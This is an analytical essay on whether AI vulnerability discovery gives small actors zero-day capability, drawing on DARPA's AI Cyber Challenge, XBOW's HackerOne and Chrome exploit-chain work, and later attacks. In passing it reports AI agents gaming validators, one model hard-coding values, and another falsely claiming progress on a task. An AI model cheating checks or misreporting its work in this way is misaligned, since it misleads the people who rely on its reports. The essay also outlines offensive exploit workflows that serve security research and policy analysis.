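# Does AI-driven vulnerability discovery give small actors zero-day capability? The evidence from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, XBOW and later attacks

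## Zero-day flaws and three views of who gains from cheap discovery

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix the flaw, and people also use it for an attack that relies on such a flaw. An n-day is a flaw that is already public, usually with a fix available, and it remains useful to attackers while some users have not installed the fix. An organisation can protect itself against most n-days by updating promptly, but updating does not help against a zero-day because there is no fix to install.

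Ablon and Bogart (2017) noted in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, that many and perhaps most attacks rely on known flaws rather than zero-days. But attacks that do use zero-days have been serious. Stuxnet, the worm that compromised Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four in Microsoft's products. Finding flaws of that quality and making them usable took rare experts and often months of work, so states and their suppliers held most of the best ones.

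AI systems now find flaws too. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest for software that finds and patches flaws without human help. In 2025, an AI system from XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where organisations pay outsiders who report flaws. Small actors here are individuals, criminal groups and small firms without the budget and staff of a state agency. Whether AI puts zero-days within their reach depends on how much of the old difficulty lay in finding flaws and how much in everything that comes afterwards.

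### From flaw to attack

Researchers first look for flaws by reading the code or by fuzzing, which means automatically testing a program with huge numbers of varied inputs to find ones that break it. Fuzzing works well on new or simple products. In popular, older software, other people have usually found the shallow flaws already, so researchers have to look several layers down.

A crash is a symptom of a flaw, so the researcher traces it back to the code responsible and works out how to cause it at will. The result is a proof of vulnerability, an input that shows the flaw is real by making the program misbehave, usually by crashing it. People who hunt for bug bounties, which organisations pay to outsiders who report flaws, often stop here. Many crashes lead no further. The researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed estimated that anywhere from 0.5% to 50% of crashes turn into something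 usable, a range so wide that the product and the person searching must matter a great deal.

The attacker then needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the attacker wants, such as running commands on the target. Getting an exploit to work once on one machine is easier than making it reliable. Targets run different versions with different settings and under different loads, and some researchers test each combination about a thousand times. Two exploits in the RAND data took two years or more to finish because of reliability problems, and one of them kept working in the laboratory but failing outside it.

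Phones and browsers add another obstacle, because they run risky code inside closed compartments. A successful exploit may only get the attacker into the first compartment. A full chain joins several exploits to get through every layer of a product's protection. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a full chain for iPhones built on multiple zero-days. Several commercial surveillance vendors and suspected state actors had been using it since at least November 2025.

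Then someone has to deliver the attack and often keep it hidden, which may include removing traces from the target's logs. The exploit only provides a way in. A separate program, called an implant, maintains access and does the spying or damage. Implants are so hard to maintain that one estimate in the RAND study put their price at $1 million each.

A small criminal group does not need everything that an intelligence agency needs. An extortionist has to tell the victim about the attack eventually, so staying hidden for months matters less. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, argues that the best use of a zero-day for criminals is to hit many targets fast.

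### Times, lifetimes and prices before AI

The best public baseline comes from the RAND study. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, spanning 2002 to 2016, from a private research group whose name they withheld. Some of its members had worked for states. The group took a median of 22 days to build a fully working exploit after it found a flaw worth exploiting. Almost a third took a week or less, and one in ten took more than 90 days.

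The records did not show how long it took to find each flaw. People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that finding a flaw generally takes longer than exploiting it, and that setting up the software and equipment for the search can easily take a month. By these accounts, the step that AI seems to make easier first was the slower one.

The exploits in the collection also lasted a long time, with an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before someone else found and disclosed the underlying flaw. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders exposed only about 5.7% of a given stock in a year. The figures come from a single group, and the lifetimes rest on 127 exploits, but they explain why a state would store zero-days until it has the right target.

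Few researchers could write dependable exploits against hard targets. Ablon and Bogart put the number in this top tier at between 300 and 3,000. The experts they asked did not all count the same people. One estimated about 1,500 worldwide, while another thought that 3,000 worked for US defence contractors alone. Below the top tier were a middle tier that could handle easier targets, often with borrowed tools, and a much larger number of bug hunters who found flaws but did not develop exploits for them.

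Exploit prices reflect scarcity. Experienced exploit developers often earned $120,000 to $140,000 a year. At the upper figure, plus the 40% that Ablon and Bogart add for an employer's other costs, 22 days of work costs about $12,000. Most exploits sold to governments and their contractors went for $50,000 to $100,000. The difference is not all profit, because the $12,000 excludes finding the flaw, equipment and failed attempts. But Ablon and Bogart concluded that most of the cost of a zero-day came from its value and the lack of supply, and only a minor part from labour. If they are right, the wages that AI saves matter less than how many more people it enables to produce an exploit.

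They also concluded that "any serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a state monopoly. But money wasn't the only barrier, because some sellers were selective about their customers. One research group had only three or four.

Prices for the hardest targets have since climbed. The broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a full exploit chain in 2019, and by 2024 it was offering up to $9 million for one that needs no action from the phone's owner, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Its 2024 list also offered $5–7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $3 million for exploits of Google's Chrome browser, according to SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*. Brokers like this claim to resell mostly to government agencies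 and contractors, 9to5Mac noted. *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, quotes a news report that called a rival broker's earlier price increase a sign of growing demand and of targets getting harder to break.

Prices are far lower at the bottom of the market. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* found that buyers on criminal forums typically offered $2,000 for an n-day exploit and over $10,000 for a zero-day. Brokers also pay much less for flaws in edge devices, the firewalls and similar equipment between an organisation's network and the internet, according to Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*. "Zero-day capability" therefore covers exploits whose prices differ several hundredfold. A small group could become able to produce the cheaper ones and still be far from able to carry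 out a silent attack on an iPhone.

### Three views of who gains

One view is that AI is giving small groups a state-level capability. Google's threat analysts gave a similar warning in September 2026, which Townsend (2026) covered in the trade press article *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. By November they were describing attacks in which AI agents had weaponized flaws on their own, as Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*.

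On 7 April 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the company was withholding from general release. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic engineers "with no formal security training" asked the model in the evening to find a flaw that would let them run commands on a remote machine. By morning they had "a complete, working exploit". Engineers at an AI company are hardly typical beginners, but these engineers got the exploit without the one skill that had kept the top tier small.

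Mohan Pedhapati, co-founder of the security firm Hacktron, concludes more bluntly that with enough computing power and a stronger model, "exploit development is largely a solved problem". His *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* describes how an OpenAI model built a full exploit chain for a recent version of Chrome in three days, at a cost of $1,597 in model use. That figure is not comparable to the $3 million on Crowdfense's list, because the model started from flaws that Google had already fixed and so built an n-day chain, while Crowdfense pays for flaws that nobody else knows about.

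The policy worry comes from how quickly such abilities spread. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argued that the risks need mitigating before the capabilities "widely proliferate". In *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Anthropic wrote, "Within months, we expect these capabilities will be widely accessible".

Others argue that AI makes experts more productive but does little for people without skill. In spring 2026, Ron Masas, a researcher at the security company Imperva, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to build a working attack on Apple's Safari browser. The model identified the flaws and helped assemble the exploits, but Masas wrote in Security Boulevard's *Hacking Safari with GPT 5.4*, "You still need someone who understands what they are looking at". That person also has to filter out the noise and steer the model when it stalls. Masas says one expert can now pursue many lines of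 inquiry at once, when before there was only time for one.

Pedhapati partly shares this view. "The judgment stays human", he writes, and his own experiment partly supports this. He had found serious flaws in widely used products before, he gave the successful model a few nudges, and he stopped two other models when he decided they were getting nowhere. David Lie and Bruce Schneier add that Mythos is strongest on widely used software and weakest on bespoke, old or industrial systems, a point that the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* takes up. On those systems, Mythos may succeed only for "whoever brings the domain expertise the labs lack".

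The argument has a precedent. Ablon and Bogart observed that books, talks and courses on exploit writing had become widely available from about 2007, but few people could write a good exploit for a new flaw. They compared it to cooking, where anyone can follow a recipe but not everyone can be a chef. The comparison is weaker if an AI model writes the exploit. Even if it holds, it concerns skill, while the worry about small groups is mostly about their size. The top tier of exploit developers in 2017 included contractors who worked alone. A criminal group with one such person could gain a great deal from AI, even if the AI were useless to beginners.

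The third position is that defenders gain the most, since they own the code and can fix it first. A software maker can search its product before release, with access to the source code and the people who wrote it. One good fix then removes the flaw for everyone who installs it. DARPA's organisers and contestants made this case in September 2025 on the podcast episode DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025).

Michael Brown, of the runner-up team Trail of Bits, repeated the usual complaint that defenders must protect everything all the time, while an attacker has to be right only once. He said AI had long promised the scale needed to "tip the scales back in favor of defenders", and the contest had delivered it. Andrew Carney, who ran the challenge, said discovery was important but "patching is where we really change the game". Taesoo Kim, who led the winning team, imagined every developer working alongside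 an AI security expert, able to "fix ahead of attackers". Kathleen Fisher, then head of the DARPA office responsible, spoke of "learned helplessness" about insecure software and of a possible future "where software does what it's supposed to do and nothing else".

Fisher called the contest a first step, and much remains to be done. All seven finalists published their systems, which attackers can download as easily as maintainers can. A fix also protects users only after they install it. The time between a fix's publication and its installation is called the patch gap, and during it attackers can exploit the former zero-day as an n-day.

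For this reason some people expect attackers to gain first and defenders to win in the end. The clearest example is Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic, who compare AI to fuzzing. People once feared that fuzzing would help attackers, and it did, but it has since become a standard way to secure open-source software. Carlini and colleagues likewise expect that with AI "defense capabilities will dominate" in the long run, but that "the transitional period will be fraught". Attackers could have the early advantage if AI companies release strong models carelessly. Published fixes are also a danger, because the model could turn a fix into an exploit without human help, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Masas, despite his doubts about unskilled attackers, agrees that this barrier is "mostly gone".

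Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to the model so that they could fix important software. Anthropic said it aimed to give defenders "a durable advantage". The company also had a commercial interest in the story. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, remarked that Anthropic had little to lose and much to gain from the buzz. Like Anthropic, it nevertheless predicted that defenders would be ahead in the long term, after a "tricky" transition in which advanced attackers may adopt the tools sooner.

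Three questions of fact divide these views.

1. Is discovery cheap? Nearly everyone quoted here assumes that it is or soon will be. But a low cost per flaw matters only if the flaws are new, serious and in software that people depend on.
2. Does a found flaw become a working attack in a small actor's hands? Here Google's analysts and Masas part company. It is also where Anthropic's researchers saw the greatest danger. What concerned them most about Mythos Preview, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, was that it could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then join those into a complete attack.
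3. Do fixes arrive first? The case that DARPA's organisers make needs fixes that reach users' machines, including old and neglected ones. If they do, cheap discovery uses up flaws that attackers could have kept for years. If they come late, each published fix shows attackers where to look.

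## How cheaply AI finds flaws: DARPA's challenge and XBOW's leaderboard run

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge produced unusually good public figures on the cost of finding flaws. The organisers planted most of the flaws, so they knew how many there were to find, and they recorded what every team spent. XBOW's run on HackerOne provides little evidence about cost, but it took place on real companies' live systems.

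### The design of DARPA's final

Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Each finalist's software, called a cyber reasoning system, had to work without human help once the round started. The systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*, having studied the source code of all seven systems and the organisers' database. Some of them built the winning system and others ran the contest, so they are not independent, but they document plenty of failures.

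The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects written in C and Java, including curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, drawing on old ones but not copying them, because the models might have seen the originals in training. In 16 of the 48 scored challenges, a system had to search a whole project. In the other 32, it saw a recent change to the code and had to judge whether the change had introduced a flaw. Eight challenges contained no planted flaw and tested only whether the systems could find real ones.

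Every scored challenge came with fuzzing harnesses, which are small programs that feed test inputs into one part of a project. The organisers did not score five challenges that had no harnesses. Writing a harness takes some expertise, because its author has to decide which parts of the project an attacker could reach. The systems therefore started with some of the setup done, whereas someone attacking an unfamiliar product would have to do it themselves.

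Fuzzing and language models made up for each other's weaknesses. A fuzzer changes inputs at random and keeps the ones that reach new code, but it gets stuck when a program accepts only, say, valid PDFs or correctly compressed data. A language model can read the code that handles the input and work out what it will accept.

Six teams had models create starting inputs for the fuzzers, usually by writing short scripts to generate them. Five teams also had models build inputs meant to trigger a particular flaw. When an input failed, it still went to the fuzzers, in the hope that random changes to it would trigger the flaw. Three teams also gave the models data on which code the fuzzers had reached.

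### What the systems found

Together the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Carney's slides for the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give success rates of 77% found and 61% patched, out of 70 planted flaws. The organisers later concluded that there had been only 63, so DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% and 68%. It wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems identified, when it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found.

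A year earlier, in the semifinal, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The two rounds used different challenges, so not all of the improvement came from better systems.

The real flaws matter more to a would-be attacker. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, including one that the software's maintainers had found and fixed in parallel. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects, and the systems patched 12 of them. Every system found at least one. These were new flaws in software that people use, but the counts don't show how many an attacker could have exploited.

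### What each flaw cost

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task" and compared it with bug bounties, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. Carney defines the $152 as the cost per success, where a success could be a proof of vulnerability, a patch, a correct verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking these. One flaw could produce several successes for each of seven teams, so $152 is not the cost per flaw.

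The teams spent $359,000 in total, so $152 per success implies about 2,360 successes. But the submission figures in Zhang and colleagues' paper give only about 430 correct submissions once duplicates are removed, so the $152 figure is probably based on a count that includes duplicates. One system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

The $359,000 works out to about $6,600 per distinct planted flaw found and $8,300 per distinct planted flaw patched, or about $14,400 for each of the 25 real flaws. All three figures overstate what a single searcher would pay, because seven teams searched the same code and the same money covered both planted and real flaws. Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up, reported that its system found 28 flaws and patched 19 for $39,600, or about $1,400 per flaw found.

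These figures exclude development costs. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system in the year before the final, far more than most small actors could afford. But anyone can now download the resulting systems. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) announced a version that runs on a typical laptop, with an AI budget suited to individual projects. *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes a public framework that brings several of the competition systems together for general use. Zhang and colleagues caution that the systems as entered were designed for cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, so a small team would still have to adapt them.

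Language models accounted for $82,000 of the $359,000, and the rest went to ordinary computing. The team 42-b3yond-6ug spent $1,100 on models and relied mainly on conventional fuzzing, yet earned the second-highest score for discovery. It finished sixth overall largely because a bug in its own software stopped most of its patches from counting. Its discovery score raises the question of how much of the discovery was due to AI.

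### How much the AI added

Zhang and colleagues tested this by running ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, on the same flaws. It could find 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to need more structure. The fuzzers had an advantage because the researchers ran them only on harnesses that led to a flaw.

The competing systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing could not, and Zhang and colleagues credit the language models for most of the difference. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system had access to the change that introduced the flaw, which indicated roughly where to look. An attacker studying a newly published fix gets a similar hint. The result is weaker evidence of how much these systems would help someone search a large, mature product without such a hint.

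Seven flaws defeated both approaches. Some required several steps of encryption or encoding, and the models' small errors added up along the way.

Many of the planted flaws were also easy to find. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, called the ones in his project "rather straight forward" in *AIxCC curl details* (2025). Three were near-copies of one another, each in a network protocol that the organisers had made up. He suspected that many existing tools could find them, and that the harder part was separating them from the other possible problems those tools report. He added that he had hardly looked at the other projects, where the flaws may have been harder. But the organisers' notes on several C projects show that some flaws were meant to be simple to find, because their purpose was to test patching and the sorting of duplicates.

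Because so many of the flaws were easy to find, reliability did most to decide the ranking. Team Atlanta won with 393 points, against 219 for Trail of Bits, and was the only one of the top three to keep scoring throughout. Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori both stopped scoring partway through, probably because Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. The skill to build a reliable system is less scarce than the ability to find deep flaws, but a small group still needs someone who has it.

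Patching flaws was much less reliable than finding them. The share of submitted patches that were correct ranged from 23% for the team All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain to 100% for Shellphish, which submitted only 11. Team Atlanta's share was 84%. Zhang and colleagues also tried two simpler AI patching tools on the planted flaws and had experts check the results. Of the patches that passed every automatic test, 38% from one tool and 46% from the other were wrong. Some of these stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. This weakness affects defenders but not attackers, who don't need to write patches.

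The Fuzzing Brain team is the finalist most like a small actor. It was among the smallest, and AI wrote over 90% of its code. It came fourth, and *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's system found 28 flaws, including six zero-days, and patched 14. The team members were university researchers with $2 million in funding, and their final run cost $75,400. But the result suggests that a handful of experts can now build, largely with AI, a system that would once have needed a big engineering team.

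In the 2025 final, teams had to prove vulnerabilities in real software but did not have to turn a crash into an exploit. According to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), machines in DARPA's earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, found, exploited and patched flaws, but in simplified programs.

The final also used models from 2025 or earlier, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues describe a jump in capability in early 2026 and include Claude Mythos Preview among their examples. The final's results are therefore best read as a minimum for what such systems can do now.

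### XBOW on HackerOne

The XBOW system that topped HackerOne's US leaderboard in June 2025 consists of AI agents, which are language models that can run tools, look at the results and decide what to try next. XBOW had already tested them on practice exercises and on open-source projects, where they could read the code. On HackerOne they had to probe companies' websites and online services from the outside.

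HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands of potential targets, so XBOW first had to choose among them. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the company used language models and some manual work to extract the rules of each bug bounty program. It then scored the targets by how promising they looked and grouped near-identical sites to avoid repeating work. One program removed XBOW because its rules did not allow automatic scanners.

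The agents then looked for flaws, and separate programs called validators checked their reports. XBOW researcher Dolan-Gavitt (2025) uses a medical example in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* to explain why validators are needed. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test for it is right 99% of the time. Among a million people, the test correctly identifies 99 of the 100 who are ill but also gives a positive result to about 10,000 healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Flaws are rare too, so a model that is usually right about them will still raise mostly false alarms.

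XBOW required its agent to supply evidence that ordinary code could check. When the researchers controlled the target, they hid a random string where no outsider should be able to reach it. An agent that returned the string had found a real flaw. The researchers could not plant strings on a company's live website, so the agent had to supply other evidence, such as a web address that a program would open in a browser to see whether the attack worked.

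Models still sometimes satisfied a validator without finding a genuine flaw. Dolan-Gavitt describes three such occasions and notes that "cheating is easier than finding 0day". Some flaws are also hard to check automatically. If a flaw lets one customer see another's records, for example, a program can only detect it with the rules for who is allowed to see what. XBOW says that some of its validators also used a language model.

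XBOW describes the findings as fully automated, but its security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. The results are therefore hard to compare with those of people who submit whatever a model produces, a practice that has burdened maintainers with AI-written bug reports.

XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The outcomes it lists add up to 1,044:

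| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved by the organisation | 130 | 12% |
| Accepted but not resolved | 303 | 29% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 | 20% |
| Informative (noted, no action needed) | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

XBOW writes that the organisations confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but this is contradicted by its own figures, in which organisations had accepted or resolved about 41% of the reports. Many of the duplicates were presumably real flaws that someone else had reported first, and XBOW says that many of the "informative" reports were excluded by a scheme's rules about which flaws it would consider. It seems fair to conclude that well over a third of the reports were both valid and new, which is impressive for a system at this scale.

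XBOW also reports that organisations rated 54 of its submissions over 90 days as critical in severity, 242 as high, 524 as medium and 65 as low. About a third were high or critical.

### What first place means

HackerOne's leaderboard ranks participants by the reputation they earn from reports over a set period, so it rewards volume. This gives a system that can test thousands of websites at once an advantage over a person who spends three months on one difficult target. XBOW was surprised to come first without a backlog of reports from previous quarters, which suggests that timing and quantity matter a lot. The ranking doesn't show that XBOW was better than the best human researchers at finding the flaws that states pay for.

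Most of these reports also concerned flaws in individual companies' websites, unlike the zero-days in the RAND study. Such a flaw may be unknown to the company and very damaging to it, but it gives an attacker access to only one victim and is gone once the company fixes it. A zero-day in a phone, browser or firewall works against everyone who runs the product until each of them installs a fix. An extortionist might be satisfied with a website flaw, but an intelligence agency usually needs a product flaw because it has particular targets in mind.

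XBOW also found flaws in some products, including Palo Alto Networks' GlobalProtect, which lets staff connect to their employer's network. The GlobalProtect flaw affected more than 2,000 machines. A flaw in an edge device like this can let an attacker into many organisations.

A separate XBOW experiment offers better evidence on products. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues collected web applications that anyone can download and run, planted secret strings in them, and had agents attack each one 100 times for each type of flaw. They reported 174 flaws and had about 650 more waiting. At the time of the talk, 22 had entries in the public catalogue of known flaws. Of the reported flaws, 46% were of a type that usually works only if a user clicks a malicious link, and 6.3%, or about 11, let an attacker run commands on the server. The inexpensive search found many modest flaws and a few very serious ones,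 and an attacker may need only one serious flaw.

XBOW calls itself "a startup with limited resources", and it is small compared with a state agency. But it had raised large sums from investors and employed specialists like Dolan-Gavitt, a professor with ten years of experience in software security. It used that money and expertise to build the agents, the validators and the system for choosing targets. Unlike the DARPA finalists, it did not release its finished product publicly, so a criminal group would have to build its own version or steal one. Such a group could, however, ignore bug bounty rules and skip writing reports. XBOW gave no running costs for the leaderboard run, so we can't say what each flaw cost to find.

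The two results are good evidence that finding flaws in open-source code and ordinary websites has become cheap, at least for people who can build or run the tools. They are much weaker evidence about phones and browsers, where few shallow flaws remain. Neither project tested beginners or required a full chain of exploits through several layers of protection, although XBOW later attempted one against Chrome in 2026. XBOW's agents came closer to real attacks than DARPA's finalists, because proving a website flaw often means carrying out a harmless version of the attack.

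## Whether a found flaw becomes a working attack in a small group's hands

In August 2026 XBOW built a full exploit chain against Google's Chrome browser. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) reports that the work ran from 2 to 7 August and cost about $40,000 in usage fees for GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. Google paid XBOW $250,000, the first award Google made for a full Chrome chain under rules it introduced in April.

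The chain joined three previously unknown flaws. Chrome runs the code in a web page inside two nested barriers, called sandboxes, and the chain got through both. XBOW's demonstration opened the calculator on a Windows computer, but an attacker could have started any program as soon as the user loaded a web page, without a click or a download.

### Six days and the months before them

Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four took about six to nine months to build a Chrome chain, or 24 to 36 person-months. At the upper salary in the RAND study, with an employer's other costs added, that work would cost roughly $390,000 to $590,000. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) says that Dolan-Gavitt was the only researcher who built the awarded chain with the agents. One person's pay for a week plus the $40,000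 comes to about a tenth of the earlier cost.

That comparison leaves out XBOW's preparation. The company set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. By August it had people and methods that had already broken Chrome once, and much of what it learned presumably carried over to the second attempt, so a newcomer with $40,000 is unlikely to get the same result in a week. Two months for a first attempt is still far less than six to nine months.

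XBOW split the attack into several parallel campaigns, including a broad search for flaws, separate efforts against each barrier, and one to fit the pieces together. The agents read Chrome's source code, tested ideas, produced proofs of vulnerability and wrote first drafts of the exploits. The researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected unproductive searches and decided which pieces to join.

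XBOW also prepared backups for parts of the chain. One version relied on a flaw that Google already knew about, which could have disqualified the entry. XBOW swapped in another piece, and the chain still worked. A less experienced team with the same agents could have lost the chain at that point.

The award was about six times the AI bill, and Crowdfense's top price of $3 million was 75 times the bill. If much of that $3 million is due to scarcity, the price should eventually fall once many teams can repeat what XBOW did.

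### A team with little browser experience

Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a slower project by a smaller operation. Three people at Calif, a security company, worked part-time for three months on a Chrome exploit chain of five flaws. They found the first flaw in March 2026 and had a reliable exploit by early June, with help from Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Google paid them $117,000 in total. If each of them worked half-time, the project took four or five person-months. Calif says top firms used to need six months to a year of full-time work to build such a chain, which is close to Dolan-Gavitt's estimate.

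Calif's chain did not go as far as XBOW's. It ended in Chrome's graphics process, which has more privileges than the process that displays web pages but is still restricted. An attacker would have needed at least one more step to take control of the computer.

Quang Luong, who found all five flaws, had "virtually no background in browser research", but was already a security researcher and had capable colleagues. Browser exploitation had been a narrow specialty within security research, and Calif describes it as limited to an "elite circle". AI seems to have let someone with general security skills enter it in months.

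Luong's method depended on judgment. He chose what information to give the model, asked it for a shortlist of flaws that might be exploitable, and then confirmed or rejected each one in conversation with it. Calif believes that choosing what to show the model was the decisive factor in finding the flaws.

The team also let Claude try on its own to move the chain from a test program into the real browser. Claude tried many strategies and failed until someone gave it a hint of a few words, then solved the problem immediately. When the researchers could not work out how to recover some data exactly, Claude in turn pointed them to a mathematical result they hadn't known would help. Calif concludes that "neither side could have done this alone".

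Calif made its exploit reliable in a couple of weeks of occasional work, whereas reliability problems had delayed two of the exploits in the RAND data by years. The team's first complete demonstration, in early May, failed too often. Claude and Codex did most of the fine-tuning with little guidance, and the exploit then succeeded nearly every time. Calif specifies one version of Windows and one version of Chrome's engine for its tests, so the result is weaker evidence of reliability against varied targets. Neither Calif nor XBOW had to deliver an attack unnoticed or keep an implant running afterwards.

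The amount of human help has been falling. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Mohan Pedhapati spent about 20 hours over a week getting a Claude model out of dead ends as it wrote an exploit for a copy of Chrome nine major versions out of date. The model cost $2,283 to run. Three months later, Pedhapati gave GPT-5.6 only "limited nudges" when it targeted a recent version.

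Both experiments started from known flaws. Pedhapati describes the July result as a "full renderer exploit", meaning it took over the process that displays web pages. XBOW's chain also had to escape that process. The human effort needed for the easier task has clearly fallen, but it doesn't follow that the harder one now needs only a little human help.

All of these accounts come from security companies that benefit from the publicity, and teams that spend $40,000 and fail have less reason to write about it. Google confirmed XBOW's flaws and paid for both chains, so there is little doubt that the exploits were real, but it is much less certain how often such projects succeed.

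### Who can use the strongest models

A model's maker can refuse to help with an attack. A few days after XBOW finished its chain, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it offers only to approved security researchers and firms. *OpenAI发布GPT-5.6-Cyber* (钟, 2026) reports results from OpenAI's internal test of high-risk security requests, such as developing exploit chains and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol with all its safeguards completed 1.5%.

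Most of that difference probably comes from refusals, because GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the restricted model on a standard test of exploit writing. In one example from OpenAI, the restricted model complied with a request for a program to bypass the protection on a Mac's stored passwords. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, even in the version that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders.

XBOW's success with GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% completion rate in OpenAI's test. XBOW may have faced fewer safeguards than an ordinary customer, or its requests may have looked more like legitimate research than those in the test. In either case, an anonymous buyer might not have been able to repeat what XBOW did in six days, even though the model is sold publicly.

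Such limits achieve little if attackers can download a model nearly as good. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a user or watch what that user does with it. In one comparison, Hacktron asked several models to write the same exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.5 each completed an exploit that could run commands on the target. Two open-weight models from Chinese companies, Kimi 2.7 and GLM 5.2, escaped the engine's inner sandbox but did not complete the exploit.

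The open-weight models were also unreliable. GLM was the most likely to cheat, for instance by hard-coding values that the exploit should have worked out. DeepSeek performed worst and falsely reported reaching a stage of the task. An expert can catch such false reports, but a beginner may not notice them.

Hacktron guesses that open-weight models are about four months behind. It rates the best two as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Pedhapati guided through an exploit in April. An expert who also spent about 20 hours might therefore get a similar result from a free model. If the four-month gap holds, by about the end of 2026 open-weight models would match the model XBOW used in August.

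The gap depends on the task. In another experiment, listed in *Security research & insights*, Hacktron gave five models the same working exploit and a new target. Two frontier models got in, but the three open models did not, even with the exploit already written.

Open-weight models do better at finding flaws. Hacktron ran eight models on a web application with 15 flaws that its maintainers had since patched, and found the open-weight models only narrowly behind. Each model worked inside Hacktron's software, which organised some of the work. An attacker would need to build or borrow something similar.

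A model's low price can make up for some of its weakness. XBOW's Ziegler told CyberScoop that cheaper models, given more time, can "leapfrog the big frontier model". He said this had not worked half a year earlier because an open-source model on a long task "would just get lost".

A real attacker had less success with AI. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* describes a Chinese actor who had DeepSeek select targets and attack them through known flaws. In minutes, the model did targeting work that would have taken people hundreds of hours, but its attempts to break in failed. Meanwhile, the actor was attacking other systems by more traditional means.

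Access limits therefore still seem to matter at the last and hardest stages of an exploit. They give defenders months more to prepare, mostly against people who lack the expertise to complete those stages themselves.

### Attacks in the wild

XBOW's chief executive, Oege de Moor, says attackers are already moving with the speed and ease of the Chrome project, according to 中央社's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), a Chinese version of the company's press release. The best-documented attacks so far are more modest.

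In May 2026 Google's threat analysts reported that a criminal group had used AI to build a working zero-day exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls it the first confirmed case. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. The group planned to use it against many targets at once, but mistakes in implementing the attack probably interfered with that plan. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a fix.

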